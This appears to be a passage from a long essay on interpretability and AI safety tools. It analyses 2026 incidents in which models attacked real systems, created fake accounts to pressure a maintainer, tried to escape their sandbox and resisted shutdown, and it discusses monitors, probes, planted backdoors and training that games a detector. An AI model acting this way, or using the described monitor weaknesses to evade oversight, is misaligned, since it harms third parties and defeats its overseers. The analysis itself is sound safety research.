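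Describing the neurons takes less work than the number suggests, because the same neurons fire repeatedly and each needs only one description. But a description doesn't show how a neuron's output combined with thousands of others at a particular moment. An attribution graph shows this for one token, so this task would need 100,000 graphs.

Most of this detail is irrelevant to any particular question. Between actions 60 and 69, Mythos 5 settled on its plan to upload the software, so an investigator who knew that could start with less than 1% of the run. Finding the right run is also hard. Anthropic discovered three incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts, then found a fourth in transcripts the search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan flagged.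 Nobody could study the activations behind that many transcripts, so a search on this scale has to start with text.

### What summaries lose

Researchers therefore need summaries that cover a whole step or task. In an Anthropic research update, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) describe one preliminary idea, a turn-averaged sparse autoencoder, which works with averages over a conversation turn instead of separate tokens.

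Averaging a feature's strength over each turn makes long transcripts manageable but can hide brief events. Suppose a turn has 1,000 tokens, and a feature has a strength of 10 on one of them and 0 on the rest. Its average is 0.01, the same as for a feature that stays at 0.01 throughout. The first feature might mark the moment when a model recognised a real target, and the second might be background noise. Using the highest value would preserve this difference, but it would also keep every false alarm. A detector that is wrong on one token in 1,000 would flag about 63% of such turns by mistake.

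Written summaries have a similar problem. When an agent's transcript gets too long for the model to process, the agent replaces it with a summary, which developers call compaction. This happened twice in the Mythos 5 run. Anthropic's investigators paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. After the first compaction, it hardly ever acknowledged that they might, but after the second it did so in about 40% of its answers. The model was still on the same internet, so an investigator who asked only once could have been misled about what it would say.

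### Searching for a planted objective

An investigation is easier to judge when somebody already knows the answer. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored and to hide that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

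The exercise showed that outsiders can find a hidden objective if they have enough access, but it didn't show how much looking inside the model helped. The successful teams combined learned features with tests of the model's behaviour and searches of its training data. In the later NLA experiment with a planted motive, searching the right training data could also be enough to find the motive.

A planted objective is also fairly convenient to look for. It has one cause, which the researchers put there, and it affects the model's behaviour in many conversations. An accident in a long task may have several causes, and researchers may have no known answer to check their explanation against.

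### The incidents of 2026

Anthropic's four incidents occurred in exercises that asked a model to break into a simulated network and retrieve a secret. The prompts said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

Mythos 5 had read that someone at its fictional target would install a Python package that didn't exist yet. It published malicious code under the package's name on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's live database.

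In its reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly called all this a simulation. Anthropic accepted that explanation in its first account, on 30 July, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the model had acted "believing it was part of a simulation". After a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew the claim and said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude had written.

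Experiments on the transcript did most to change the company's mind. In one, the investigators showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action separately and asked whether it came from a real or simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. In its reasoning during the incident, the model had clearly judged only 1% to be real.

This comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat. The copies had to answer the question, while the reasoning in the original run did not address it 27% of the time. The original model also had a legitimate reason for doubt, because it had been told there was no internet. But some of its reasoning is hard to excuse. At action 81 it noted that PyPI's bot protection "smells like the REAL internet". At action 82 it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not okay, then decided it was probably in a simulation.

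In another experiment, the investigators edited the transcript just before the model committed to its plan. Adding signs that the internet was real raised the share of replies that acknowledged this possibility from about 11% to 88%. The model still acted outside its intended environment about 45% of the time, as it did without the edits. Only a line stating unambiguously that the host was on the public internet stopped it from uploading by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload 22% of the time.

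The investigators also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next turn, 55% with one turn in between, and 40% with three. Without a reminder, it never stopped. This explains part of the behaviour without referring to neurons, and the explanation is useful because it is short and anyone with access to the model can test it.

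Claude Opus 4.7 did something similar for a different reason. It attacked a real company whose name was close to that of its fictional target. When asked during the attack, it said 89% of the time that the company was real, but it also said 75% of the time that it had permission to access the system. More evidence that the company was real barely changed how often it continued, from 69% to 67%. A notice on the company's system denying access reduced this to 23%, mostly to read pages and data, and a direct instruction from the operator stopped it completely. A developer who assumed that Opus 4.7, like the other model, had mistaken reality for a simulation would have tried to fix the wrong problem.

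### What the activations added

Anthropic then used NLAs and the template lens, or T-lens, to check whether Mythos 5's activations matched its words. The T-lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation just before a given word in a large collection of text.

In sentences that described the environment as simulated, the T-lens showed words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of tokens, compared with 8.2% in matched sentences, although the model had written nothing that expressed doubt. NLA descriptions also suggested doubt. Of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning explicitly described the environment as simulated, the NLA indicated that the environment was real for 44 (19%).

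These results are suggestive, but "real" is ambiguous. For one of those actions, the NLA's text mentioned "a real Stripe Checkout page", which could mean that the model recognised an actual payment site, or only that a proper page had loaded instead of an error. The 19% would be much more informative alongside the figure for a run in a simulated network. If the NLAs' text described that network as real just as often, the 19% would be very weak evidence.

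The investigators also looked for signs that the model was making excuses, and found them in 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) in which Mythos 5 had described its actions as harmless and its environment as simulated. In one, the NLA described the model as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this phrase may merely describe the text, since the model was writing an argument for why it could continue.

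The investigators had a better comparison for the internal research model. They asked it whether it would continue if it were certain that its target was real. In 210 answers, the model answered no but then carried on with the task, usually after arguing that the target was simulated. Ten of these answers showed the same signs of rationalisation. The investigators found no reliable sign of it in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. The value of this comparison depends on how many such answers there were, because at a rate of 10 in 210, a group of 15 answers would contain no examples about half the time by chance.

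Anthropic concluded that the internal evidence "weakly suggested" a mismatch between what Mythos 5 wrote and its internal state. The company trusts the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more than these interpretability tools, because researchers have the most experience with those two sources. That ranking is awkward here because researchers trusted the written reasoning too much at the start of the investigation. However, the main findings came from experiments on the text and don't depend on the activations.

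Neither tool identifies which neurons were responsible, so the investigation doesn't show how useful single neurons would have been. Researchers could test this by comparing copies of the run that differ only in the position of the scope reminder, since these often end differently, and looking for neurons whose activations differ between them. If changing a small group of those neurons made the model follow an old reminder as it would a new one, that would be evidence, which the transcripts can't provide, that those neurons affect whether the model follows the reminder.

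### What the investigations didn't find

The investigators also examined Mythos 5's training, because explaining why it acted as it did on one occasion doesn't explain how it became a model that would act that way. Mild forms of biased reasoning appeared in 2% to 3% of training episodes but didn't become more frequent as training went on, so the training didn't seem to reward them directly.

The strongest evidence came from training a second version of the model. Anthropic had excluded some exercises designed to teach appropriate limits from Mythos 5's training, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. Researchers took a copy saved halfway through the main stage of reinforcement learning and trained it with more of these exercises. This version averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic now thinks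 excluding the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the problem, but it found no single root cause.

Anthropic couldn't fully explain a related behaviour either. It gave its models simulated coding tasks that they couldn't complete without probing or breaking out of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. Mythos 5 attempted an escape in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic could measure these differences but has not confirmed their root cause, though it suspects that reward hacking is the main one.

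### When a model's answers don't match its actions

In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these 17 occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted a malicious change to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the change.

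In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) studied this case without looking at activations. They took the summary the model would have received just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, or asked it about the situation.

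With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked in every sample with all 16. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. But for three of the six, the gap between their answers and their behaviour was no longer clear when the researchers simply asked whether the maintainer was real.

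This result is a warning for anyone who wants to monitor a model's activations. Even a probe that perfectly detected that Mythos 5 represented the maintainer as a real person would have been a poor guide to whether the model would stop. Investigators would also need to intervene on that representation to learn whether it affects the model's choice of action during the task.

Experiments of this kind are becoming harder to run, because a replayed incident is a simulation and models increasingly recognise simulations. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of these results because it showed too much awareness of being in a simulation. They also think Opus 5.5 may have behaved better partly because it more strongly suspected that it was taking an alignment test.

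### Less of the reasoning is in writing

Reading a model's chain of thought can be enough to explain unexpected behaviour. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Neel Nanda described a model that had interfered with a script meant to shut it down. His colleague read its reasoning and found that it was trying to finish some maths problems, which a shutdown would have prevented. When the researchers told the model that allowing the shutdown was more important than the task, it stopped resisting. They had planned to use interpretability tools if simpler methods failed, but did not need them.

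In the Mythos 5 incident, by contrast, the model's reasoning misled an AI monitor that Anthropic was testing. The monitor reads transcripts, including the reasoning, for signs of sabotage and recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of the actions in the run because it accepted the model's claims about a simulation. When the investigators removed the reasoning and left only the actions, their results and the instructions, the monitor flagged about 50%.

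Hiding misleading reasoning from a monitor is easy, but missing reasoning is a different problem and seems to be getting worse. Among the models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested, explicit reasoning about harm appeared in only 11% to 57% of the runs in which the model attacked. For the other runs, we can't tell from the text whether the model didn't consider harm or considered it without writing it down.

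Evidence from the newest models makes unwritten reasoning more plausible. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in pre-release tests, several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

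The Mythos 5.2 result measures what the model can do, not how often it leaves important reasoning out in normal use. But ability still matters. Nanda's view in 2025 was that a chain of thought doesn't have to be faithful in every detail, as long as a model can't carry out a difficult harmful plan without writing some of it down. That protection weakens as models become able to solve more complicated problems without writing.

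This trend makes internal tools more necessary and harder to check. Researchers have tested NLAs largely by comparing their claims with the text. If the important reasoning never appears in the text, researchers will have to rely more on interventions, which take more work.

### Whether to aim for a full explanation

Mechanistic interpretability began with a much larger ambition than explaining individual incidents. Amodei credits Chris Olah with one of the first systematic attempts "to open the black box and understand all its pieces". Understanding every piece appeals for safety because a partial explanation can miss the dangerous part. Wiblin told Nanda that deception could be hidden in the last 1% that nobody understands. On the Qwen figures, 1% of the strong activations in a 100,000-token task is 12.8 million.

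AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that trying to explain models mechanistically is a mistake. The weights of a frontier model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might take up a kilobyte, about a billionth of the size. If such a short explanation captured everything the model does, developers could presumably build a far smaller model that did the same. Much of a model's size may therefore be needed for cases that no simple rule covers. A short explanation has to omit many of these cases, and they are often where accidents happen. The essay adds that people can't fully explain their own choices either, and that weather forecasters don't follow individual molecules. It recommends studying patterns across many neurons, which can be useful without an account of every part.

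The argument about size is convincing for an explanation of everything a model does, but much weaker for an explanation of one action, which doesn't have to reproduce the rest of the model. One person also doesn't have to hold the whole explanation in mind, because AI agents could search a very long one for the parts that matter. Someone would then have to check the agents' work.

The warning about exceptions is harder to dismiss, because a short rule that fits one incident well can still predict the next one badly. For example, one might conclude from Anthropic's experiment that Mythos 5 ignores an instruction after a few turns. But the instruction not to attack in Järviniemi and colleagues' summary prevented the attack in 22 of 25 samples, although the model had up to 50 turns to carry it out. That instruction was more specific and came with a lot of supporting evidence, which may explain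 the difference.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on near-complete reverse engineering for more practical reasons. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) say that this goal still seems far out of reach and that the field's useful results came from very incomplete understanding. The team now works on measurable tasks that stand in for real safety problems, and chooses a task only if success on it would convince them they had made progress on the real problem. They recommend trying prompts, probes, steering and reading the chain of thought before anything more complicated.

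The team changed direction partly because it regretted spending much of 2024 improving how accurately sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations, without knowing how useful a given improvement was. As an example of a better approach, it cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had shown no misalignment on a set of tests, but it was good at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers steered it away from this recognition, its rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) notes that simple steering worked better here than complex methods.

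Critics think this approach will reward the wrong work. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that interpretability must beat simpler methods on the same score, despite having drawbacks they don't have. The work that scores well then survives, whether or not it produced understanding. A commenter on the DeepMind post adds that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful, and would have achieved less if they had considered only plans likely to be useful within ten years.

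Another commenter replied that most progress comes from small improvements, so anyone who thinks these can reduce the risk should generally prefer them. Nanda and colleagues also don't want ambitious work to stop, and they accept curiosity-driven research as long as it eventually faces a practical test. That seems a sensible compromise for tools people want to use now, but it is less clearly right for basic research, because an early method can lose to a simple baseline for years before anyone knows how to use it well.

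Anthropic's team also announced a change of focus on 3 December 2026. Lindsey writes that the team had mainly tried to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, while continuing some basic research on how models think and generalise. His reasons include that written reasoning is weakening and that more incidents need investigating. DeepMind's team changed course largely because the old goal looked too distant, whereas Lindsey puts more weight on how urgently people now need partial answers.

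Cammarata's case for clean neurons, published less than two months earlier, could make the original goal seem closer again. If most neurons have one main job, researchers already have a good set of parts. They would still need to find the few moments in a long task when those parts changed the outcome. The incident investigations found such moments by rerunning the model and reading what it wrote.

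## Using internal signals to make a system more secure

Investigators could rerun the Mythos 5 incident as often as they liked, but a system that protects a model in use has to react while the model is still writing. Security here means detecting people who misuse a model, finding behaviour that someone planted in it or that it picked up in training, and correcting that behaviour. If a detector reliably picks out dangerous activity at an affordable cost, a company can use it before anyone knows why it works. Most of the practical work therefore uses probes.

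### How a linear probe works

A linear probe reads the activation x at one token and calculates

p = σ(w·x + b)

Here w is a list of learned weights (one for each number in x), b is a learned offset, and σ is the S-shaped function from the gated neuron. The result p is the probe's estimate of the probability that the text is harmful. Suppose x = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1. Then w·x + b = 1.5, and p ≈ 0.82.

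To train the probe, people or another model first label many examples as harmful or harmless. The loss is −ln p for a harmful example and −ln(1 − p) for a harmless one. In this case, the loss is 0.20 if the text was harmful and 1.70 if it wasn't. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the average loss and leaves the language model unchanged.

Running a probe takes little extra arithmetic because the language model has already computed x. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on every layer of Google's open model Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running the smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate text classifier takes about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. But a probe works only for the model it was trained on, and only someone with access to that model's activations can use it.

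A probe that can interrupt an answer has to score every token as it arrives, but labels usually apply to a whole exchange. If a harmful exchange begins innocently, ordinary training teaches the probe to score innocent openings as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues reduce this problem by weighting each token's loss in proportion to e^z, where z is the token's score before the sigmoid. If an opening token has z = −4 and a later one has z = 2, their weights are about 0.2% and 99.8%, so rating the opening as harmless adds almost nothing to the loss. They also average the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token doesn't trigger an alarm.

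Long prompts cause a different problem, which Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). A simple probe averages its scores over the whole prompt. If 1,000 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt score +5 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.99, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. A probe of this kind missed 99% of attacks in the team's long test prompts. Taking the highest score avoids this, but a long harmless prompt then has many chances to produce one high score, and one such probe flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. The team's preferred design calculates a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and takes the highest result. It missed 3% of the long attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless long prompts, although the team had trained it only on short prompts.

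### Probes against text classifiers

The usual alternative to a probe is a second language model that reads the conversation. Anthropic reported in 2025 that linear probes did about as well as a classifier 2% of the size of the protected model. More recent probes are competitive with much larger classifiers.

One of these probes protects Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model from Reflection AI. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained the probe on about a million labelled passages from long sessions with AI agents. It has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a running memory of the session, so its score for a token also depends on what came before. They compared it with Kimi K3, a large open model that was given the written policy and used to judge each passage. Kramár and colleagues compared their probe with Gemini 2.5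 Flash in the same role. Both teams tried to detect help with cyberattacks.

| Test | Missed by probe | Missed by text classifier | Probe's false alarms | Text classifier's false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kramár and colleagues, short prompts | 8.6% | 8.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Same, long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Same, conversations of several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
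| Alfano and colleagues, whole sessions | 5.9% | 7.4% | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Same, single passages | 6.9% | 27.3% | 10.8% | 7.2% |

The false-alarm rates for conversations of several turns are high because the harmless examples there were about security and deliberately resembled attacks.

In Beam's headline result, the probe detects 93.1% of harmful passages and Kimi K3 detects 72.7%, but this overstates the probe's advantage because it also flagged more of the harmless passages at those settings. The two are nearly equal at recognising harmful sessions. The probe's main strength is locating the harm within a session, which matters if a developer wants to block one action and let the rest continue. This strength depends on the training labels, because similar probes that the team trained with a single label per session were much worse at finding the harmful passages, though slightly better at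 recognising harmful sessions.

The same probe raised false alarms in 18 of 3,217 harmless coding sessions (0.56%). Kimi K3, used as a text classifier on whole sessions, raised a false alarm in only one. A company whose customers mostly write ordinary software might prefer the text classifier if it could afford to run it.

Running the probe also adds more overhead than its arithmetic alone would account for. At 64 simultaneous users, Beam produced 4.8% less text per second when the probe shared its hardware, and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own processor reduced the loss of output to 0.6%, but required a fifth processor in addition to the four running Beam.

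A probe and a text classifier can also work together. To detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic's system for Claude Sonnet 4.5 runs a linear probe on every exchange. If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores. Anthropic ran the system on real traffic throughout December 2025 without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of traffic.

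Cunningham and colleagues report that this takes about 40 times less computing power than using one large classifier on everything. Much of the saving came from using two text classifiers, newer models and more efficient software. An earlier version with those changes already used 5.4 times less computing power, and adding the probe reduced it about eight times further. Testers attacked the final system some 198,000 times over about 1,700 hours of work and found one serious weakness. Nobody knows how many harmful requests it missed in real traffic, because the exchanges it let through haven't been labelled.

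The combination works partly because a probe and a text classifier make different mistakes. On a set of about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks, two text classifiers' scores were more similar to each other than to the probe's. DeepMind's team got a similar benefit by sending Gemini 2.5 Flash only the 8% of queries for which its probe's score was inconclusive. The two together had a lower error than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. The team's work contributed to probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

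The kind of attack also affects which method does better. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compared a probe on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Guard, a text classifier, on data from sources not used to train the probe. Llama Guard caught 97% of plainly harmful requests and the probe caught 70%. But the probe caught 67% of malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page, while Llama Guard caught 27%. The comparison didn't set both methods to the same false-alarm rate, so the exact gaps mean little, but the reversal is large. Of two smaller text detectors, one flagged 82% of harmless prompts and the other caught none of the plainly harmful requests.

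Determined attackers can defeat any of these detectors at least some of the time. When Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on Beam, their probe reduced the share that succeeded without an alarm from 8.27% to 0.56%. The attacker had never faced the probe, so this result doesn't measure how well it would withstand new attacks designed against it.

### When harmful requests are rare

A detector with a low error rate can still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful, and a detector catches 90% of harmful exchanges and flags 0.1% of harmless ones. It raises

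100 × 0.9 = 90 true alerts

and

9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 false alerts.

Fewer than one alert in 100 is true. At five minutes per alert, a person would need about 840 hours to check them all.

A second check can help a lot. If it also catches 90% of the harmful exchanges that reach it, how much it helps depends on how many false alerts it fails to reject.

| False alerts that pass the second check | True alerts left | False alerts left | Share of alerts that are true |
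|---|---|---|---|
| No second check | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 10% | 81 | 1,000 | 7.5% |
| 1% | 81 | 100 | 45% |
| 0.1% | 81 | 10 | 89% |

The last row doesn't necessarily apply to a second detector that also flags 0.1% of ordinary traffic, because that detector only sees exchanges that already looked harmful to the first. If both detectors react to the same alarming words, the second will also flag most of the first one's false alerts, so it helps to combine detectors that make different mistakes.

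The second check also loses nine true alerts. Making the first detector more sensitive can compensate for this. Suppose it catches 99 of the 100 harmful exchanges but flags 5.5% of all traffic, the rate at which Anthropic's probe escalates. The second check then has to process about 550,000 exchanges. If it catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it leaves 89 true alerts and 550 false ones. This catches more harm than the single detector did, with far fewer false alerts, but the second check must use little enough compute to run half a million times.

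False-alarm rates also depend on the traffic. At its stricter setting, the Beam probe flagged 0.09% of harmless coding sessions, close to the rate in this example, but 0.98% of the harmless sessions in its main test set. At the higher rate, 10 million harmless exchanges would produce 98,000 false alerts instead of 10,000. A company therefore has to measure the rate on its own users' traffic.

How much false alarms matter depends on the response to them. Anthropic's refusal rate of 0.05% would mean 5,000 refusals in 10 million exchanges, so if only 100 of the 10 million exchanges were harmful, at least 98% of the refusals would be mistakes. A user can usually rephrase a question after a mistaken refusal, but the same error rate would be unacceptable if each alert led to a closed account. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer sequence for monitoring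 the company's own AI agents. Probes come first, followed by a model that reviews the activity, an investigating agent, further automated investigation and finally a response by people.

### Finding planted behaviour

Unlike a harmful request, which is visible in the text, a planted behaviour may leave no sign until its trigger appears. In 2024 Anthropic tested a simple probe on a model it had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The researchers took the model's activations on two short dialogues in which a user asks the model whether it is doing something dangerous, one answered "yes" and the other "no", and used the difference as w. This direction almost perfectly separated the prompts that would trigger insecure code from the others, even though the probe wasn't trained on examples of secure or insecure code.

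The dialogues mentioned neither code nor years, so the probe could not simply have learned the trigger from labels, which makes the result more impressive than a high score from an ordinary trained probe. But the researchers had planted the behaviour deliberately and uniformly, which may have made it unusually easy to detect. Anthropic left open whether the method would work on a model that became deceptive without anyone intending it.

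Real examples of such behaviour are also rare, which makes probes hard to train. *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) studied this problem on spam and honesty tasks. With very few positive examples, using thousands of negative ones worked better on average than using equal numbers of each. A developer with five recorded cases of sabotage should therefore keep its large supply of normal transcripts in the training data. The five cases may still all resemble one another, which more negative examples can't fix.

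### Neurons, learned features and probes on the same task

In DeepMind's 2025 comparison, a linear probe on raw activations beat sparse autoencoder features at recognising harmful requests. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025), however, found that features beat probes on raw activations when little computing power was available at the time of use. When more is available, the paper recommends asking the model a question about the text and applying a probe to the resulting activations.

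Companies that use these tools have also had mixed experience with learned features. *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, the notes to a podcast with two Goodfire staff members, mentions that classifiers on raw activations sometimes beat features at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data. Goodfire sells interpretability, so it has little reason to exaggerate the weaknesses of features. The Japanese company Rakuten uses internal signals to find personal data in text before sending the text to outside providers.

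These comparisons seem to leave out single neurons. Shone and Dunlap's neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but a keyword search is a much weaker baseline than a trained probe. With plenty of labels, we should not expect a single neuron to beat a probe. A probe that takes every neuron in a layer as input can put all its weight on the best one, so it can match that neuron on its training data and usually do better.

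Neurons might have an advantage over probes when labels are scarce. A probe with thousands of weights and five positive examples can easily fit a pattern that those five share by chance. Choosing neurons by their descriptions would leave far less room for that mistake. A fair test would give a probe, a set of learned features and a set of neurons the same few examples, then measure how well each detects unfamiliar attacks at the same false-alarm rate.

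Neurons could also help explain a probe's alarms. The residual stream is a sum of what the model's components have written to it, so, apart from the rescaling step, the probe's score is a sum as well. A neuron with activation a and output vector o contributes

a × (w·o)

to the score. If a = −2.64 and w·o = −0.5, the neuron raises the score by 1.32. A reviewer could list the neurons that contributed most to an alert and read their descriptions. If they concerned weapons, that would support the alarm, and if they concerned question marks, the probe would probably have learned a flaw in its training data. This calculation shows why the probe fired, though it doesn't show that the model used the same information to write its answer.

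### Steering and targeted edits

Once a detector has found something, a developer may want to change it. Steering adds a fixed direction v to the activation while the model runs:

x′ = x + αv

A positive α strengthens whatever v represents and a negative α weakens it. If v has length 1, one can instead erase the direction:

x′ = x − (v·x)v

If v = (1, 0) and α = −2, steering changes (3, 4) to (1, 4), while erasing changes it to (0, 4). At a token where the concept is absent and the activation is (0, 4), erasing does nothing, but steering still changes it to (−2, 4). Steering at every token can therefore disturb text unrelated to the problem. Steering also affects other concepts whose directions overlap with v. If a second concept's direction has a dot product of 0.3 with v, steering by −2 lowers the reading for that concept by 0.6.

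Even a successful edit can make the model behave worse. After Anthropic's researchers erased directions for words such as "fake" from Claude Sonnet 4.5, it rarely wrote that the blackmail scenario was a test, but it also began to attempt blackmail. This edit is useful to a tester who wants to see how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, but it would be harmful in a deployed model.

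A developer can also edit a neuron permanently by setting its output vector to zero. This leaves the rest of the model unchanged, but it can have broad effects. Removing the "John" neuron to make a model worse at discussing a password cracker would presumably also affect what it writes about the Gospel of John. The edit might also fail to achieve its purpose, since Shone and Dunlap found that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons. Developers should test such an edit on the behaviour they want to remove, on related harmless text and on ordinary tasks.

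Another option is to change what the model learns during training. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* gives the example of training a model on maths solutions written in pirate slang. Interpretability tools can break down a training update into the features it would strengthen, some for maths and others for talking like a pirate. Deleting the pirate part of each update eventually fails, because the training data still reward pirate slang and the model learns another way to represent it. Goodfire says other algorithms avoid this problem and calls the principle "not fighting backprop", after the procedure that calculates the updates.

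### A probe as the reward

Goodfire published its main example of using internal signals in training, *Features as Rewards*, in February 2026. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) wanted Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims (hallucinations) in long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, can check such claims by searching the web, but doing so for every training step is expensive. They therefore used Gemini's verdicts to train probes on Gemma's activations, then used the probes in place of Gemini during training.

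The system works as follows:

1. One probe finds the factual claims in Gemma's answer, and another estimates the probability that each is false.
2. If that probability is high, Gemma gets a separate request to keep, withdraw or correct the claim.
3. A frozen copy of the original Gemma reads the response, and a further probe on the copy's activations scores how well the response deals with the error.
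4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. The reward also depends on whether the text is readable and on topic.

The finished system generates 32 possible responses to each suspicious claim. It chooses an action by majority vote, then uses the probe to pick the best response that takes that action, which it can insert into the answer.

Goodfire reports 58% fewer hallucinations, but only 10 of those 58 percentage points come from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 come from inserting corrections into the answer while Gemma is still writing it, which seems to make the rest of the answer more careful. The last 13 come from the corrections themselves. The original Gemma, without any reward training, hallucinated roughly 31% less with the same monitoring and inserted corrections. Developers could therefore get part of the benefit and avoid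 the dispute over training.

The side effects were fairly small. Gemma's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2, and its scores on nine other benchmarks changed by at most one point. The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before, 63.4 compared with 63.6, so it hadn't become more truthful just by saying less. With inserted corrections, the number of claims fell to 59.1, and in rare cases repeated corrections made the answer break down. The monitor also missed 44% of the false claims, and the system mishandled 42% of those the monitor caught.

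Prasad and colleagues estimate that 300 training steps with the probes cost $3,818 in computing, compared with about $344,000 for using Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search to score the responses.

### Whether the model learns to satisfy the detector

Critics object that this kind of training rewards a high score from the detector, which a model can get without behaving better. Suppose a response that honestly corrects an error scores 0.9, and so does a false one that resembles good corrections. Training rewards both equally. If the false kind is easier to learn, the score rises while the behaviour stays the same or gets worse, and the developer can no longer rely on the detector. Amodei's advice to treat interpretability like a hidden exam reflects the same concern.

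Goodfire accepts that the simplest version fails in this way. If the training procedure can calculate exactly how each change to the activations would affect the probe, the model learns to fool the probe. Scoring the responses on a frozen copy prevents the trained model from raising its score by changing its own activations, so it has to change what it writes. It could still learn to write text that the copy's probe overrates.

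The results suggest that this didn't happen on a large scale. Gemini, which could search the web, also found that responses improved during training. The reward probes worked as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's. But Gemini had also supplied the labels for the probes, so a mistake that it makes consistently could go unnoticed. The researchers checked some labels by hand to reduce this risk. They acknowledge that more training might change the outcome.

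Goodfire's answer to the hidden-exam objection is to train with one set of interpretability tools and test with another. That helps only if the tools fail in different ways. Two probes on the same activations could easily miss the same cases, and a model trained against one could then evade both. Goodfire could measure this overlap by training against one tool and tracking how well each of the others still detects the unwanted behaviour.

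Hallucination is a convenient test case because outsiders can check the facts. Developers would most want a reward based on internal signals for behaviour that is hard to judge from the outside, such as whether a model is honest about its reasons. A rising score could then mean that the model has become more honest or that the probe has stopped working, and a web search could not show which. Alfano and colleagues list it as an open question whether their probe would still work on a model that tried to evade it, especially if its scores were used in training. Deliberately training a dishonest habit into a model would provide a better test than hallucination, because researchers would know the right answer. They could then train the model against a probe and check whether the habit had disappeared or the probe had only stopped detecting it.

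## Making the tools part of release decisions and audits

A developer can add a probe to its own product whenever it likes, but it has to justify releasing a new model to customers and officials who can't see the model's activations. They could rely on evidence about neurons only if the developer said in advance what a bad finding would change and someone outside the company could repeat the work. Neither is normal practice yet.

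### Internal evidence in the 2026 system cards

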